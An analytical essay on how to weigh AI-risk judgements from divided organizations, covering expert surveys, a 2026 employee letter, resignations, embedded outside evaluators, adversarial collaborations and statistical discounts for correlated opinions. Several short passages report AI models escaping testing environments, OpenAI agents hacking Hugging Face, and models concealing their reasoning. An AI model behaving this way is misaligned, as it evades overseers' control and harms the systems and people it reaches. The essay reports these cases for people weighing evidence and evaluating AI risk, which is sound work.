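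Larger surveys cover people who publish on AI in general. Scher told TVW that the median researcher surveyed by the research group AI Impacts sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the median estimate in that group's third survey was a 5% chance of either extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey used several wordings of the question, which may explain the difference.

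AI Impacts invited some 20,000 people to take its survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI researchers. He declined because he thought many of the questions assumed a "doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the survey's median estimate of the risk is too high.

### What 1,134 signatures reveal

The July letter that Zhao signed, "Pacing the Frontier", covers far more people than any of the small surveys. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let countries and companies slow AI development together. The tools are for use if a slowdown "ever becomes necessary" (Fortune, 2026), so the letter doesn't call for one now. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

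In *Pacing the Frontier*, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, akrolsmir (2026), saved the list of names on 28 July, the day the letter was published. The letter then had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total rose to 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by the beginning of August, so at least some people who had not signed on the first day supported the letter.

Andrew Trask compared the number of signers that evening with each company's employee count on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who strongly supports the letter, published the figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* on his blog, thezvi.

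| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google row probably counts signers and employees from different groups. Its signers include people from other parts of the company, such as Google Cloud, but the figure of 10,219 employees is too low to cover all of Google.

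Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. That is consistent with more of them worrying about AI, but as with the COVID-19 petitions, the number of signatures also depends on how many supporters sign. Suppose 60% of the staff at both companies agreed with the letter. If one in six of those supporters signed at Anthropic and one in 18 at OpenAI, the shares of staff signing would be 10% and 3.3%, almost exactly what Trask found.

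Supporters at Anthropic were probably more likely to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed along with several co-founders, which made it safer for employees to join them and perhaps awkward not to. News of the letter may also have spread faster at Anthropic because it is half the size of OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, the organizers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the difference between the companies may depend partly on whom they approached.

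About 90% of Anthropic's employees and 97% of OpenAI's had not signed the letter by that evening. They may have disagreed with it, wanted something stronger, feared for their careers or never heard of it. The share who agreed is therefore at least as large as the share who signed. Almost a quarter of the signers withheld their names, so others who agreed may have thought even an anonymous signature was too risky.

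Signers also had very different beliefs. In comments on thezvi, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" and says we must slow down together to survive. His colleague Dean Ball doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to plan for one. Another colleague, who posts as viemccoy, is "not in favor of stopping" and looks forward to a galaxy full of artificial superintelligences.

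The letter's wording made this possible. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's hacking incidents, while signers could take it to mean the end of humanity. He also objected that the opening sentence plays down a disagreement over whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2–20% or more than 90%. Mowshowitz agrees that the letter is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but approves, because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer people. Because its wording is so ambiguous, the letter is a poor measure of what its supporters believe.

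Only employees of AI companies could sign the letter, which excluded MIRI's own staff. The letter therefore can't show how those companies differ from evaluators, charities or universities. Agreement on this letter also doesn't mean that the companies agree about other risks. The programmer Simon Willison points out that, shortly before this letter, Anthropic's name was missing from an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

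### Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter, resigned on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) notes that both companies had already lost prominent staff over safety.

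Coxon described an affiliation gap between his two employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood". His account is valuable because few people can compare the companies from the inside. But he spent only four months at Anthropic and may have known only a small part of each company.

The response to Coxon gives a reason to doubt that Anthropic becomes calmer when people resign over AI risk, because those who stay may be just as worried. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10% and said that Anthropic didn't yet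 have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, though both take the danger very seriously. They seem to disagree about whether Anthropic makes things better or worse by taking part in the race. Similarly, the fatalists and regulation activists in Alberta agreed about the causes of climate change but not about what to do. If people leave over disagreements like this, a company could become more united behind its strategy without changing its average estimate of the risk.

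Money can also keep a worried employee from leaving. Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep, and Coxon left after four. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from boosting the company's value, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity*. A colleague with the same beliefs and far more unvested stock would lose much more money by leaving, so we can't assume that those who stay are content.

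Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press. If so, the companies resemble ExxonMobil, whose scientists accepted human-caused climate change while its advertisements cast doubt on it. Hubinger's reply is evidence that Anthropic does not strictly ban voicing such fears, at least for someone that senior. But confidentiality agreements could explain silence elsewhere. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic complained that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", as The Hill reported.

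The public also hears about some resignations more than others. Coxon's posts had more than 125 million views. An employee who left because her colleagues seemed too frightened of AI would probably not get as much attention, so we can't infer from the resignations we hear about which views people most often leave over.

### What a former employee came to think of his rivals

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives a more detailed account of influence. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before he published the letter in late November. After leaving, he had hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, safety researchers and journalists, and he writes that he was surprised by how much his perspective shifted.

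Zarkesh changed his mind more about Anthropic's competitors than about the danger of AI. He now thinks he was too prejudiced against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员*, a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. While at Anthropic he had called its culture a "hive mind", but had not realised that its distrust could make enemies of the companies it most needed to influence.

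His explanation is that Anthropic's staff have a strong altruistic reason to stay ahead if they believe their company is the most likely to do good. Their case for building more powerful models then depends on a low opinion of its rivals. A survey covering only the chance of catastrophe would miss this effect, because the institution would have changed what its staff think of its rivals.

Zarkesh changed his mind when he changed workplaces, which makes his case useful evidence of influence. But like some of the judges who took an economics course, he may have been changing his mind already. He had doubts before he left, and they might have grown even if he had stayed. He also chose whom to talk to afterwards.

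### Financial stakes and unreleased models

Tobacco companies stood to lose money if scientists concluded that passive smoking was harmful, so it was easy to guess which conclusion their funding would support. This is harder to guess for AI companies. A finding that AI is dangerous may lead to rules that delay their products, but sceptics quoted by TVW argue that talk of doomsday could lead to regulation that favours the technology giants over smaller competitors. Alarming claims about a model also advertise how powerful it is.

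For these reasons, an AI company's financial interest doesn't predict whether its staff will overstate or understate AI risk in general. It predicts their bias more clearly on narrower questions, such as whether the company's latest model is safe enough to release. On those questions, a safety team has much the same conflict of interest as a central bank economist who evaluates her own bank's bond purchases. The conflict is stronger for AI researchers who own shares in their company, because delaying a release can cost them money.

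Non-profit groups have no shares to protect, but many of them depend on a few large donors, especially Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The kind of selective funding that Holman and Bruner simulated could therefore shape this field too. If donors favour groups that expect catastrophe, those groups will hire more people and publish more, even if every researcher is honest. Nobody has yet measured whether this has happened.

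Staff at AI companies, like those at central banks, also have inside knowledge. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have said that unreleased models may become too capable to release safely, and that some show signs of concealing their reasoning, according to an Axios report described in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. People outside the companies can't examine those models unless a company lets them. If employees are more worried than outsiders about the newest systems, that may be because they have seen more of them.

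In climate science, a sceptic could download the same temperature records as a scientist who accepted human-caused warming, and the two could argue over how to interpret them. In AI, an outsider often has to decide whether to believe an employee's description of evidence that the company won't publish. Axios's sources were also anonymous, so readers can't tell how many people share their concern.

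### New recruits and old acquaintances

Anthropic had about 1,000 employees in November 2024 and reportedly listed about 5,300 in its recent IPO filing. At least 4,300 of them, or 81%, must have joined within about two years. Zarkesh also says that few people leave, so any difference between Anthropic and other companies probably comes mostly from who joins and how they change after arriving, rather than from attrition.

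Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for a responsible practice. That would be self-selection by belief, though he has an obvious reason to say it, and the recruits had other reasons to join a fast-growing company. He also asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. According to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, he claims that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. If he is right, competition for recruits makes companies' policies more alike while also sorting their employees by belief.

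People outside an organization can also judge its practices differently from those inside. In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI listed nine actions from the previous year that he thought had undermined Anthropic's safety commitments. Calvin has reasons to notice such actions, because Encode AI's purpose is to push for stricter rules. Amodei also has reasons to overlook them.

Experts on AI risk seem to move between kinds of organization more easily than toxicologists or central bankers do. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano led a safety team at OpenAI, ran the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and then joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. Such moves carry ideas between institutions. If researchers recorded people's beliefs before and after each move, they might be able to separate selection from influence.

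Experts in different AI safety institutions may have learned from the same people. A former OpenAI researcher who now advises a government may not offer an opinion independent of OpenAI's. The economists on the Federal Open Market Committee had similar ties through their universities. In AI safety, a few people may have trained, funded and employed one another within a single decade.

The field's small size makes this worse. The 2021 survey could reach most of the relevant people at seven organizations or groups with about 117 invitations, while a survey of meteorologists went to 7,062 people. AI safety has grown much larger since then, but many of its organizations still have only a few dozen employees. In a team of 20, three new recruits can noticeably change the average opinion, and a published average can reveal what individuals think.

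### How a forecast of catastrophe could turn out wrong

The Federal Reserve's staff learn within months whether they got inflation right. Later temperatures tested the projections of ExxonMobil's scientists, and a large trial tested the heart drugs. A person's "p(doom)" is the probability they give to an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and there is no such test for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it and no past case to learn from. People also don't agree on which outcomes count as doom.

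Waiting helps less than one might expect. Suppose you think that two forecasters are equally likely to be right. Ruth puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years at 10%, and Omar puts it at 1%. If ten years pass safely, Bayes' rule gives

chance that Ruth was right = 0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 48%

Ten years without a catastrophe would lower your confidence that Ruth is right only from 50% to 48%. If she had said 90% instead of 10%, your confidence would fall to 9%. Experience can therefore discredit the most extreme forecasts but leave a large disagreement among the others unresolved. If a catastrophe does happen, it may leave no one alive to learn from it.

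In climate science, agreement among specialists grew as measurements accumulated, and members of the American Meteorological Society who had changed their minds mostly credited new research. There is not yet a comparable record of evidence behind safety researchers' greater concern about AI. Some of that concern may come from careful study, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to choose a career in AI safety. It is similarly hard to tell how much of environmental economists' views comes from studying the subject and how much from who enters the field.

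Evaluations and incidents do test narrower claims. Huamani reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained access to real computer systems. Anyone who had been sure that companies could contain their current models was wrong. Mowshowitz had thought it was premature to slow down, but after the attack by OpenAI's model, he wrote that OpenAI might need to halt to fix its problems.

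Neither incident shows whether a much more capable system would try to take control, or would succeed. Even Coxon thinks today's models can't cause human extinction. AI researchers have to extrapolate from the systems they can test to stronger ones that don't exist yet. Toxicologists have a similar problem, but they extrapolate in the other direction, from large doses in animals to small ones in people.

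## How should statements from divided AI safety organizations be weighed?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of an AI catastrophe against the outcome, so a minister who hears opposite warnings from two AI organizations has to judge the people and evidence behind them. Experience in other fields suggests several ways to do this, each of which can go wrong.

One approach is to ask an organization how widely its staff disagree, rather than what its official position is. ExxonMobil's climate scientists accepted human-caused warming while the company ran advertisements casting doubt on it, and the Energy Department's own reviewers criticised the climate report it published. A useful answer from an AI company might be "a quarter of our researchers put the risk below 2%, and a quarter put it above 20%". This approach fails if staff don't feel free to answer, or if the team is so small that the answers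 identify people.

It also helps to count people rather than institutions. Counting institutes produced a one-to-one tie between North and South even when 90 of the 100 experts agreed. But a simple count of people gives most of the weight to large employers. Anthropic has thousands of employees, most of whom probably don't study catastrophic risk, while many non-profit groups have a few dozen. The result also depends on who counts as an expert. In the survey of American meteorologists, the share who said warming was mostly human-caused was 52% or 78%, depending on the definition. It is safest to report the result under several definitions.

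A reader should also check who was eligible for a survey or letter. Only employees of AI companies could sign the July letter on pacing AI development, so it can't show what independent researchers think. Eligible people may decline, as Thomas Dietterich did when AI Impacts invited him to take its survey.

### How many independent opinions are there in 100 signatures?

Suppose 100 people sign a statement about AI risk, 20 from each of five organizations. Colleagues read the same memos and argue with the same people, so the signatures probably carry less information than 100 independent opinions would. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size with this formula:

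effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of respondents, *m* is the number from each organization, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between the views of two people in the same organization. If ρ is 0.3, the result is

100 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 100 / 6.7 = about 15

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If *n* people's views are independent, their individual quirks tend to cancel, and the variance of the average is one person's variance divided by *n*. If the views of 20 colleagues are correlated, each person's quirks are partly shared by the other 19 and cancel less. The correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + 19ρ, so the average is only as reliable as one from a smaller number of independent people.

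ρ is also roughly the share of the total variance in views that lies between organizations. That share was two thirds after North and South had fully sorted. The table shows how much the answer for the 100 signatories depends on ρ.

| ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 34 |
| 0.3 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 |

Extra signatures from the same organizations add little. With ρ at 0.3, collecting 1,000 signatures from each of the five would raise the effective sample size only from 15 to 17, while 20 signatures from a sixth organization would raise it to 18. Two people from each of 50 organizations would give an effective sample size of 77.

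Nobody has measured ρ for AI safety organizations, so the 0.3 is only an illustration. To estimate it, researchers would have to put the same question to enough people at many organizations. The formula assumes that answers are equally correlated for every pair of colleagues and uncorrelated between people in different organizations. The second assumption is doubtful in a field where organizations share donors and hire one another's staff. If the correlation between people in different organizations were 0.1, the 100 signatures would count as about 7.

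The right discount also depends on why colleagues agree. If 20 people formed the same view separately and then joined an organization because of it, they still represent 20 judgements, like North's experts in the same situation. A high ρ would then mean only that five other organizations might have given a different picture of the field.

Colleagues may also agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. Suppose 20 researchers at one company have read logs in which a model conceals its reasoning. The formula counts them as about three people, which is fair, because they haven't made 20 separate discoveries. But effective sample size measures how much opinions repeat one another, not how good they are. The researchers' agreement shouldn't be treated as an error, and 20 outsiders who have never seen the logs don't become more trustworthy by disagreeing with one another.

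### When people speak against their own interest

Of the 31 reviews of passive smoking by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, only two found it harmful. Those two reviews deserve extra attention because their authors had a reason to conclude otherwise.

In an invented example, a company's safety team approves 95% of safe models and, under pressure to release, 60% of unsafe ones. The team is only 1.6 times as likely to approve a safe model as an unsafe one (0.95 / 0.60), so its approval gives an outsider only weak evidence that a model is safe. It is 8 times as likely to refuse an unsafe model as a safe one (0.40 / 0.05), so its refusal is strong evidence that a model is unsafe.

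It is hard to know where someone's interest lies, since an AI company's warning about its own model can also advertise that model. Jacob Coxon gave up shares by resigning from Anthropic, but people can also gain from the attention such a resignation brings. Advocacy groups have interests too, because they could lose donations if they lowered their estimates of the risk.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, offers a clearer case. In spring 2025, three of its forecasters gave median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, only faster and cheaper. By November they had changed those dates to 2030, 2035 and 2033, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They had become known for predicting rapid change, so the revision is some evidence of their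 honesty, though it doesn't show that the new dates are right.

### Examining the evidence, including what companies withhold

An expert's affiliation alone does not show that a claim is false. ExxonMobil's scientists made accurate projections of global warming, which anyone who rejected their work because of their employer would have missed.

Evidence should matter in the dispute over AI, because the two sides seem to disagree more about facts than about values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments about extinction, jobs and human relationships that prominent optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It concludes that the two groups differ mostly over causes and predictions. The guests are not a sample of any organization's staff, but their arguments are public, so anyone can test them without knowing who employs the speaker.

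The data are harder to get. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

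ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, which went against his company's interest. He also argued that publishing the details would speed up other developers and so increase the danger. This may be true, but it also suits Anthropic, and outsiders can't test it without seeing what the company removed.

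### Outside evaluators inside the companies

If the public can't see the evidence, a company can let independent people see it on the public's behalf. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk staff. They can't see customer data or privileged legal correspondence, and they usually can't see the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say so publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

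Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms it has not worked with before. Its first choice was Accenture, which it will pay directly and with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had publicly opposed such commercial ties. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the partners credible but concludes that their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

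The main objection to this arrangement is that the company chooses whom to let in and can choose someone else next time. Evaluators may soften a report without anyone asking them to, much as a central bank economist may avoid a finding her managers would dislike. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged something like this after they investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. According to Reuters, they stood by their findings but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

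Evaluators who sit among a company's staff for months may also come to think like them. Even a two-week economics course seems to have changed how federal judges ruled. Evaluators could show any such change by recording their estimates of the risk before they arrive and when they leave. A company could also invite two teams that expect different answers.

Even a fully independent evaluator can answer only some questions. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative beyond the settings tested.

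### Making opponents work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and often design a test that both sides accept. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk over eight weeks in spring 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The table gives each group's median.

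| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people at nearly all mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

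The groups barely converged, and many participants whose estimates changed did not attribute the change to the other side's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of convergence. Both groups agreed that very capable AI was likely this century and could eventually do great harm. They disagreed about how quickly the harm would come, whether AI systems would develop goals that led to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

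Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute estimated that the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the median sceptic and the median concerned participant by about 1.2 points. The sceptics wanted demonstrations instead of theory, so they might answer differently now that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have broken out of testing environments.

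Another informative crux was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. This raises a concern about ρ, because people who wait for their colleagues to move are not offering independent opinions. Recruitment also built in some sorting, because the concerned experts came recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good.

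Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about what the stalemate meant. One argued that anyone predicting a break with history needs a longer argument than someone predicting more of the same. Another said this was probably true, but that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that doesn't persuade good forecasters is probably weak. Both points are reasonable, and the track records of superforecasters and subject experts don't settle the disagreement. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-term questions from an earlier tournament.

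Opponents in other fields have had an easier task because they could collect new data. Political psychologists have long argued about whether conservatives are worse than liberals at changing their beliefs when the evidence changes. For *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025), supporters of three rival hypotheses agreed on two studies in advance and ran them on 6,181 people. They concluded that "The Answer Depends on the Question", which is the paper's subtitle.

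Such partial results are typical. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Few had abandoned their theories, but many had come to see when each side's theory held. Their answers are probably too favorable, since nobody who had failed to finish a project replied. Tetlock also helped run the AI project and has long promoted the method.

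A 2025 successor on AI worked better because it asked a narrower question. At a two-day workshop in July, participants from the *AI 2027* team and the rival *AI as Normal Technology* camp, which expects AI to spread gradually like electricity, looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint article, which the others revised until it represented their views. In the article, published in Asterisk, both sides agree that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, that nobody has solved the problem of making AI follow human values, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

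The two sides still disagree strongly about the long term. One expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, while the other expects the slow process of learning from the real world to hold it back. But a minister deciding whether to require independent audits doesn't need to wait for them to settle this, because both sides support audits.

### Mixed panels and anonymous surveys

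A mixed panel asks people from different camps the same questions without requiring them to agree. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small one, with eight experts and ten superforecasters, on how AI might speed up AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a larger survey from May and June 2026, in which both experts and superforecasters thought AI was more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050. Agreement between groups with such different backgrounds is more informative than agreement within one organization, though both groups may have read the same news.

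The objection to mixed panels is that whoever chooses the members largely determines the average. If everyone in the 2023 collaboration had held their group's final median, the average risk estimate would have been 10% with 11 people from each side, 15% with 16 concerned people and six sceptics, and 6% with six concerned people and 16 sceptics. None of these averages would have matched any member's own estimate. Reporting each group's estimates separately avoids this problem. An equal split can also create false balance if the field doesn't divide equally.

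Anonymous staff surveys could show how divided each company really is. METR has gathered staff opinions at Anthropic, though about productivity rather than danger. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A similar poll could ask about catastrophic risk, preferably with an outside body collecting the answers.

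Staff may not trust a promise of anonymity. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes his account. If employees have such fears, justified or not, those most worried about AI may be the least likely to answer.

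A technique called randomized response can help. Each employee secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals almost nothing about any one person, but the organizers can still work out the overall share:

share who truly agree = 2 × share who answer "yes" − 1

If 65% of 400 employees answer "yes", about 30% truly agree, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. In a team of 20, the margin would be about 42 points, too large for the result to be useful. The method therefore suits a large company much better than a small non-profit, and it can't account for people who refuse to take part.

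### Discounting only the other side

Anyone who learns these methods can use them to dismiss whichever side they dislike. Critics of AI companies can point to employees' shares, and critics of safety charities can point to common donors. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. used the same kind of argument when he replaced the federal vaccine committee, citing industry ties.

Suppose two opposing letters each have 100 signatories, 20 from each of five organizations. With ρ at 0.3, each letter should count as about 15 independent opinions. A reader who applies the discount only to the letter he dislikes will count 100 opinions against 15 and think the experts have settled the matter.

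The remedy is to choose the rule before seeing who said what, and apply it to everyone. The method can then produce answers that its user doesn't like. If the second letter had only 40 signatories, two from each of 20 organizations, it would count as 31 opinions and outweigh the letter with 100. Since nobody knows ρ, a careful reader would repeat the calculation with several values and draw no conclusion if the answer changed.

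Removing names before judging an argument also helps, because economists in Javdani and Chang's experiment agreed less with identical statements when a mainstream economist's name was removed. This works less well in a small field, where readers may recognise the author from the argument.

A discount should also make a reader less certain without pushing them towards the opposite view. If 100 people warn of a catastrophe and their signatures count as 15 opinions, the warning is weaker evidence of danger than it first appeared, but it still isn't evidence of safety. A partisan can still give the other side a higher ρ than their own, but if they have to publish both numbers, readers can ask why they differ.
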